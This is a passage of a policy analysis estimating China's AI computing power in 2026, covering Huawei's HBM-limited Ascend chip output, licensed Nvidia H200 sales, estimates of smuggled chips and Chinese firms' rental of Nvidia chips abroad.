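The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360. A Shenzhen broker quoted by The Information said an HBM3E unit cost several hundred dollars a year ago, which is consistent with that figure, but now costs about $4,000. If a unit is one 24 GB stack, the current price is $167 per GB, and the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory. However, the distributors may have charged much less than the final buyer paid, and their accounts don't cover other smugglers, so the true volume could be well above or below the estimate.

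### How much HBM China makes

Epoch AI's forecast of Chinese production starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much and that all of it goes to Huawei. In the forecast, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM is 75% in 2026 and falls to 65% by 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and others also need memory.

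Epoch AI says two timing assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. It treats each wafer figure as the rate at the end of the year, and it allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 would then contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started from zero in January 2025 and grew steadily within each year, it started about 106,000 HBM wafers in that period, compared with the 360,000 you get by multiplying the monthly rate of 30,000 by twelve.

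In the model, the supply of Chinese HBM in 2026 is enough for 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI assumes these are the 96 GB version, which has four stacks of eight layers each, so Huawei would need almost a million working stacks.

Recent reports make this look optimistic. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026), published on 25 November, said that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says CXMT is making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial run before the process is fully ready, and says mass production could begin in 2027. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported in early December that limited production was under way. If a wafer takes five months to become a chip, HBM3E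 wafers started this autumn can't contribute to chips finished in 2026. Any Chinese HBM in this year's 950DTs would have to come from earlier trial runs or be an older type.

The two accounts may be closer than they seem, because a million stacks is a tiny share of world output. Nvidia's 2026 chips contain about 1.7 billion GB of HBM, which Epoch AI takes to be 52% of the world total. The 23 million GB of Chinese memory in Huawei's chips would be about 0.7%, which Downing might well not call volume production. Still, 240,000 chips is probably better treated as an upper estimate than as a median. If the true number were zero, Huawei's total output in 2026 would be 1.26 million chips instead of 1.5 million.

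The quality of CXMT's memory is also uncertain. One of Popa's sources said its HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. Four standard HBM3 stacks supply about 3.3 TB/s, so a 950DT with memory that slow would fall short of its rated 4 TB/s.

### Huawei's own-brand memory and rising prices

Huawei sells the memory in its new chips under its own names, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made, so the names aren't evidence that it is Chinese. Huawei may have designed the stacks and had CXMT or XMC manufacture them, or it may be using foreign dies. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei therefore doesn't seem to expect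 Chinese suppliers to meet its needs by the time that chip comes out.

Prices show how scarce HBM has become. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier. Since the start of the year, the price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, so most of the 170,000-yuan difference in their prices probably reflects the memory and its scarcity.

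Part of the increase comes from a worldwide memory shortage and strong Chinese demand. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that even the older chip was no longer available. But Reuters reports that Chinese companies pay several times as much for grey-market HBM as buyers elsewhere do, and a worldwide shortage can't explain that difference.

The new price also makes the 950DT a worse bargain than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and found that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic and almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Both comparisons use the B300's normal price, which Chinese buyers can't get.

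### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by matching each chip with the memory that fits it. Most of the stockpiled memory is HBM2E, which is too slow and too small for the 950DT, so it goes into 910Cs. The 950PR uses the slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 950 does about 1,000 TFLOPS, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI instead divides its 16-bit speed of 800 TFLOPS by the H100's 989 TFLOPS, which gives 0.81 H100e.

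| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.81 | 348,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | About 890,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e, and a slightly lower speed for the 910C would explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. That is about 26 times Huawei's total, because Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip would be 6.6 times as fast. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

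The estimate of 1.5 million chips agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of how many Huawei expects to ship. But half of the estimate, the figure of 750,000 for the 950PR, also comes from a report of Huawei's plans, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

The usable total could be lower for several reasons. If all 950PRs were as slow as those in Huawei's Atlas 350 card, the total would fall to about 815,000 H100e. The 910C may also deserve a lower rating. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Without the 950PR, which is a poor choice for training, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 510,000 H100e.

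### Output with only Chinese-made HBM

Huawei can use its HBM stockpile only once, and the US may stop more of the smuggling. Epoch AI therefore also calculates what Huawei could make if all its HBM came from CXMT and XMC. In that case, Huawei could make only the 240,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 121,000 H100e, and the gap with Nvidia would grow to almost 200-fold.

The gap is the product of two ratios, one for the amount of memory and one for computing power per gigabyte.

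- Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at 288 GB each, contain about 1.7 billion GB of HBM. Huawei's 240,000 chips, at 96 GB each, contain 23 million GB. Nvidia has about 73 times as much.
- Nvidia also gets about 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, because its logic dies are so much faster.

Multiplying 73 by 2.7 gives 197. This figure leaves out the 950PRs, though their memory is probably also Chinese. Including them would bring Huawei's output to about 500,000 H100e and the gap to about 46-fold, but most of those chips would be unsuitable for training.

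Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to use many more wafers for HBM by 2028 and to have better yields, which would shrink Nvidia's advantage in memory to 11 times. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times. Huawei would then produce just under 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million, a gap of about 100-fold.

The second ratio grows because Nvidia is increasing its chips' computing power much faster than their memory. At 4 bits, the B300 does 47 TFLOPS per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will do 38 PFLOPS with 256 GB, which is 148 TFLOPS per gigabyte. Huawei can't match this increase because SMIC's transistors are less dense.

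Memory would still limit the number of Ascend chips in 2028, under the model's assumption that logic dies and packaging are not the bottleneck. But more memory would help Huawei less than in 2026. With as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei could produce more than a third of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 but only a ninth in 2028. Huawei could put more logic on each chip to use its memory better, but then it would need more wafers from SMIC.

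The 2028 figures depend heavily on the Rubin Ultra's design, which is not final. Early reports said it would have 1 TB of memory, while more recent ones mention versions with as little as 192 GB, because HBM is scarce and expensive for Nvidia too. If Nvidia put 1 TB on each chip, the same amount of HBM would supply only a quarter as many chips, and the gap would be about 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

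Huawei does better when compared on memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating answers. Epoch AI puts the bandwidth gap at 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028.

### Tenfold smuggling and an optimistic 2030

Epoch AI tests whether more memory could close the gap. The first test assumes that Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. Its output then rises from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in November 2026, it would cost several hundred billion dollars. Huawei would also need logic dies for about 11 million Ascend 960s.

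The second test is about production in 2030. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then, and the share it uses for HBM could grow from 9% to more than 30%. Together, these changes would increase its HBM wafer production tenfold. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that all Chinese makers together process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and that 30% are for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

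In this case, Huawei would make about 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably have grown further by 2030. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 384 GB of memory and twice the speed of the 970.

### Why other estimates differ

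Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimate for 2025 probably depends mainly on whether it counts chips with foreign parts. Huawei had enough TSMC dies and stockpiled HBM to make 800,000 chips even if SMIC and CXMT had produced almost nothing. American officials may have been estimating what China could make by itself, in which case 200,000 is much more plausible. An estimate of how much training compute China has should include all the chips, but a forecast of future production should exclude those that relied on the stockpile.

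McGuire's median case follows the high end of reports about Huawei's plans, which ranged from 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also writes that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, had already estimated 805,000 for 2025, which is about the same as McGuire's "high" case for that year. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026, so McGuire may have confused the two years.

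For 2026, Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI have similar figures for chips with Chinese HBM, 250,000 to 300,000 and 240,000 respectively, but their totals differ by a factor of five. Nearly all the difference comes from chips that Epoch AI includes with memory from other sources. These include 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for leading language models, and 430,000 910Cs with HBM from a stockpile that Patel and colleagues had expected to be gone. The remaining 80,000 chips use smuggled HBM, which their forecast excludes. The 950PRs are the best starting point for choosing between the two totals, since they account for most of the gap and are the easiest to check as Huawei ships them.

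Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers, so their similar figures for Chinese HBM are not independent evidence. Epoch AI's figure of 13 million stockpiled stacks also matches SemiAnalysis's. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about the wafers or the stockpile, both estimates are wrong.

Estimates of Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's vary much less than estimates of how many chips Huawei will make. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s, or about 1.3 million H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. That is almost 50% more than Epoch AI's own estimate, but McGuire also expects Nvidia to make more chips, 6.75 million instead of 5.9 million, and puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire expects that percentage to fall in 2027 to 2% in the high case and 1% in the median case, even though the number of Huawei chips doubles in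 both.

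## Counting US chips that enter China, licensed and smuggled

Smugglers have probably brought more computing power into China since 2024 than Nvidia has sold there legally. Legal sales that reached the mainland in that period total about 260,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled, counting only through the end of 2025. The legal figure is fairly reliable because Nvidia reports its sales, but the smuggling estimate could be off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

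### The chips Nvidia designed for China

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to stay within successive US export limits, but the H200 is an ordinary chip that American companies also use.

| Chip | When the US allowed sales to China | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022–2023 | 0.32 |
| H800 | 2023 | 1 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025, and again from July 2025 | 0.15 |
| H200 | From January 2026, with a licence | 1 |

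The H800 was a good training chip, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The H20 is much less useful for training. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, or 220,000 H100e, which works out to about 1.5 million chips. The H100e figure understates the chips' value for inference, because an H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100.

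H20 sales barely resumed after the US lifted the ban. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Nvidia sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of its next earnings call. Beijing had started to restrict H20 imports. An estimate based on even the low end of Nvidia's range would have been about 40 times too high.

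### The conditions for selling the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to sell chips like the H200 to China. Under its new rule, BIS says it will consider each application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than the H200 or AMD's MI325X. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out what the seller has to certify.

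- The total processing performance (TPP) it exports to China and Macau is less than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the US.
- The US has enough of the chip, and the exports won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the US will test the chips to confirm their performance.
- The buyer has adequate security, and no prohibited party will use the chips, either directly or by remote access.

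The volume cap is a ratio, so the number of chips it allows depends on American purchases. The seller also has to identify the buyer's remote users in China and several other countries.

The testing requirement also gives the government a way to charge for the sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must be imported to reach an American laboratory, and a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on them. The tariff applies to two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, which match the H200 and the MI325X, and it exempts chips for American data centres. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the import instead. The government had also announced a 15% fee for the H20, but it still hadn't issued a regulation for the fee when Nvidia reported its results in August 2025.

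### From licences to deliveries

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports a limit of 100,000 chips per company, so the licences allowed at most about a million H200s. That maximum is roughly four times the number of AI chips SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in 2026 with Chinese memory, but only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output, 890,000 H100 equivalents.

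Beijing kept most of the H200s out of the mainland. In January, according to Mayer Brown, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing the chips, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up in August, by which time ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). But Beijing made companies keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

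Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy, which is the best count for late 2026. It fits the reports that several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. The number is unlikely to grow soon, because Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's new sales forecast includes no such chips, but that alone proves little, because the company also assumed no Chinese data-centre sales in its forecast for the quarter to 25 October and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

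AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives a much larger number, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That figure may be too high, because if Nvidia had sold all of them for $2.4 billion, it would have charged only $4,000 a chip. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university paid 437,350 yuan per H200 in October, or about $65,000. That is a mainland price in a shortage, and Nvidia surely charges less. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, enough for the 40,000 on the mainland and another 40,000 in Hong Kong.

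Earlier sales can't easily explain the rest, because Kessler's July statement also covered Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia or its partners still own most of the stockpile and haven't booked it as sales, or perhaps the two sources overstated its size.

An estimate of China's computing power in December 2026 should therefore include about 40,000 licensed H200s and list the Hong Kong chips separately. If the stockpile is real, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to China's computing power in 2027 by approving the imports. That is equal to two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output, and all of the chips would be suitable for training.

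### The arguments over the sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the US harms its own industry by giving up the Chinese market, which he valued in late 2025 at about $50 billion a year. Sales to China give Nvidia money for research, and the 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would earn the government roughly $600 million. Supporters of the sales also hope to keep China dependent on American technology, since every Nvidia sale takes a customer away from Huawei and its software.

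Opponents of the sales point to the computing power China gains. A million H200s could complete almost seven training runs the size of Grok 4's at once in 100 days. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued at a hearing in January that even a private buyer may put that power to military use.

The other objection is that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American companies. In late 2025, Nvidia listed memory and foundry capacity among its supply constraints. A million H200s contain 141 million GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for about 490,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would provide about 1.1 million H100e at 8-bit precision. So if memory limits Nvidia's output, each H200 sold to China deprives other customers of about as much computing power as China gains. The seller has to certify that this won't happen, but it is hard to see how anyone could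 check when memory is scarce. A bill before Congress, the GAIN AI Act, would instead give American buyers first claim on the chips.

So far, both the benefits and the harms have been small. Sales of $2.4 billion are about 5% of the yearly market Huang described. The 40,000 chips on the mainland are just over a quarter of what a 100-day run of Grok 4's size needs, and a company with only 10,000 of them would need four years for the same run. One weakness of the dependence argument is that it assumes Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), China had already turned away most of the chips before Nvidia stopped shipping, to support its own manufacturers, although its big computing companies wanted them.

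### What the smuggling cases have in common

Chinese developers have strong reasons to want restricted US chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. Selling restricted chips inside China is legal, so dealers can advertise openly. They also earn large margins. In one case on Epoch AI's list, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million.

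Public records contain little evidence of smuggled HBM but much more of smuggled whole servers. Typically, a little-known company outside China, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers and says it will use them in its own data centre. The servers then pass through further intermediaries to the real buyer in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland.

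Often the supposed buyer has no plausible use for so many chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of the servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The prosecutors say that most of the servers reached China, but the only shipments to China they put a value on were worth $510 million, so even in this case the total is unclear.

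Many of these cases are still allegations. The head of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Nvidia at first couldn't find about 50,000 chips belonging to Megaspeed, a company that rents chips to Chinese customers, but later said it had located "substantially" all of them.

### Estimating what the cases miss

Counting only documented chips gives a tiny total. C4ADS found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 export shipments from 2023 to 2025 worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 440 chips at the universities' average price. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in available records.

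Epoch AI starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, in 2024 and 2025. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI then corrects for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected.

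A simplified calculation shows how heavily Epoch AI's estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. If three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the total to 153,000. Its median assumption is that the authorities and the press detect 25% of smuggling, and dividing by that gives about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's full model has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate explains most of the spread.

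Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate for smuggled chips is little more than a guess. It is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators catch perhaps a quarter to a third of cases. Epoch AI expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than many other illicit goods, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

The second method starts from the dealers in China:

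smuggled chips per year = number of dealers × chips per dealer / share of the trade that goes through dealers.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 smuggled chips, and that a median of 82% of smuggled chips passed through these dealers. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer. Multiplying these and dividing by 82% gives a total of about 144,000 chips. CNAS, whose method Epoch follows, estimated a median of 140,000 for the same year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It warns that these data are probably unreliable because sellers can claim any number of chips.

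Epoch AI's dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the whole period to the end of 2025. Averaging the two methods gives a final estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either method's own because the model lets errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. This is justified only if the errors are unrelated, but both methods use some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

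Some of the published estimates also share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 to estimate 452,000 H100e through 2025, and the dealer half of Epoch AI's model started from the same figure.

Grunewald cites a report in The Information alleging that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If these are separate from the cases Epoch AI had listed by April, they would more than double the number of chips allegedly smuggled. The estimate of total smuggling should rise proportionally less, because such a large discovery would also mean that investigators miss a smaller share of the trade than Epoch AI thought.

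### Converting gigawatts into chips

SemiAnalysis uses a third method, comparing the number of chips that leave the factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), it concluded that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding those designed for the Chinese market. It didn't state the period covered or the power per chip, so converting the figure to H100e requires assumptions.

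A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s draws about 14. Adding 10% for cooling and other equipment gives roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100 or H200 chip and 2 kilowatts per B200. Epoch AI's case list implies that one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Chips in the 1.5 GW | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s and H200s | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
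| Half of them B200s | 1.7 kW | 880,000 | 1.5 million |
| All B200s | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.9 million |

The middle row is the best starting point because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million chips, which implies 1 kilowatt each, about what a B200 uses without the rest of the server or the cooling. If SemiAnalysis did mean the power of the chips alone, 1.5 gigawatts of B200s would be almost 3.8 million H100e.

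SemiAnalysis's middle figure of 1.5 million is more than twice Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis published it almost a year after the end of the period Epoch AI covers. The two estimates would agree if smugglers brought in about 880,000 H100e in 2026, up from the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

Trade statistics offer a rough check. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find in *No Red Flags* that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap is therefore a useful measure of indirect trade, but it includes ordinary servers, which China can buy legally.

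Nanos and colleagues identify AI servers by their price. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case with about 141,000 H100e, and at the same ratio $11 billion would be about 620,000. Adding the 660,000 for earlier years gives almost 1.3 million H100e, close to the 1.5 million.

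This somewhat supports SemiAnalysis's claim, but it isn't an independent test because the same firm made both calculations. Server prices have also risen with the memory shortage, so the same money buys fewer chips. The 1.5 gigawatts might also include licensed H200s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong would need 840 megawatts, more than half the total. Adding SemiAnalysis's figure to the licensed imports could therefore count some chips twice.

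The next table puts the estimates side by side.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Chips in university purchase records | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips |
| CNAS | All smuggled chips | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Epoch AI | Publicly alleged cases | 2024–2025 | 282,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | All smuggled chips | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
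| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | Not stated, published November 2026 | More than 1.5 GW, or about 1.5 million H100e at 1.7 kW per chip |

### Training on smuggled chips

A smuggled H100 is as fast as any other, but it may be hard to use in a frontier training run. Many dealers sell in small lots, and one told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 per order, a company would need almost 600 orders to collect the 146,000 H100s for a run of Grok 4's size. It might also end up with a mixture of A100s, H100s and B200s. The faster chips would then sit idle at every step until the slower ones finished, unless engineers divided the work to suit each type.

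Buying in bulk avoids this but attracts attention. Epoch AI cites a case in which a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation on site. Some smugglers have evidently bought in bulk anyway. The Super Micro case involves allegations about roughly 80,000 chips in complete servers. If the allegations are true, a single buyer could have built a large, fairly uniform cluster from part of that supply, but outsiders don't know how the chips were divided among buyers.

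Smuggled servers are also harder to repair. In a large cluster, a chip fails every few hours, and the owner of smuggled servers can't openly ask Nvidia for replacement parts or engineers. The owner has to keep spares, which leaves fewer chips for training, or rely on independent repair shops.

The chips are also expensive, and supply can stop without warning. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. By late October 2026, a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about triple the price a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If the halt lasts, it would close some of the main smuggling routes, and a developer that had planned its next cluster around them would have to redo its plans.

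Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by renting smuggled chips from someone else in China. Chinese financing filings appear to show that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a leading developer can use smuggled chips while another company buys them and takes on the legal risk.

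## Measuring the US chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in another country and train a model on them without importing any. In one reported deal, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia. Those chips equal roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), more than twice the computing power of all licensed H200s that have reached mainland China. Until November 2026, US law did not restrict most such rentals.

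### Why controls on shipments left rentals open

When a Chinese firm rents chips abroad, the chips stay abroad. Engineers in Beijing log in, upload their code and data, train the model and download the finished weights. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each, which fits on one hard drive. Training data can take up much more space, but people can carry it abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at eight per server.

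Export controls apply when someone ships a controlled item or transfers it to a new user or use. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS had no general control on AI chips then, but this position still stood when it introduced the chip controls in 2022, so a data centre could rent chips to a customer who would have needed a licence to buy them.

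Tang and Tran call remote access to US chips "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import them. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule might have closed part of this gap by requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but the November 2026 rule deleted that requirement.

### Subsidiaries that buy and data centres that rent

A Chinese company can use chips abroad by owning them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them from a company with no Chinese parent. The two are legally different, even if the chips sit in the same building in Malaysia. BIS says a sale to the subsidiary has required a licence since November 2023, while a sale to the independent company usually required none until November 2026.

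The requirement for subsidiaries became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had restated some of BIS's earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster writes that companies could no longer be sure which parts were still valid. BIS ended this uncertainty for subsidiaries on 31 May 2026 by stating that it would enforce the requirement.

By then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have been receiving Nvidia's best chips for almost a year. Nobody has published a count of these chips. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. An estimate of Chinese computing power should therefore include any chips that subsidiaries bought during that period and assume that the guidance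 limits only later purchases.

The guidance also did nothing about rentals from independent companies, so it gave Chinese developers another reason to rent.

### The reported rentals

The Wall Street Journal reported the ByteDance deal in 2026. ByteDance was working with Aolani, a Southeast Asian cloud company, which planned to install the 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in just over five months.

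The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Alibaba was training its newest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. It also reported that Tencent was using Nvidia chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection, which had set aside most of about 15,000 Blackwell-generation chips for Tencent.

| Case | Reported size | H100e | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
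| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About 90,000 | How many chips Aolani has installed |
| Tencent and Datasection, Japan | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips | Up to about 38,000 | Tencent's exact share |
| Alibaba, Southeast Asia | Not reported | – | Number and type of chips |
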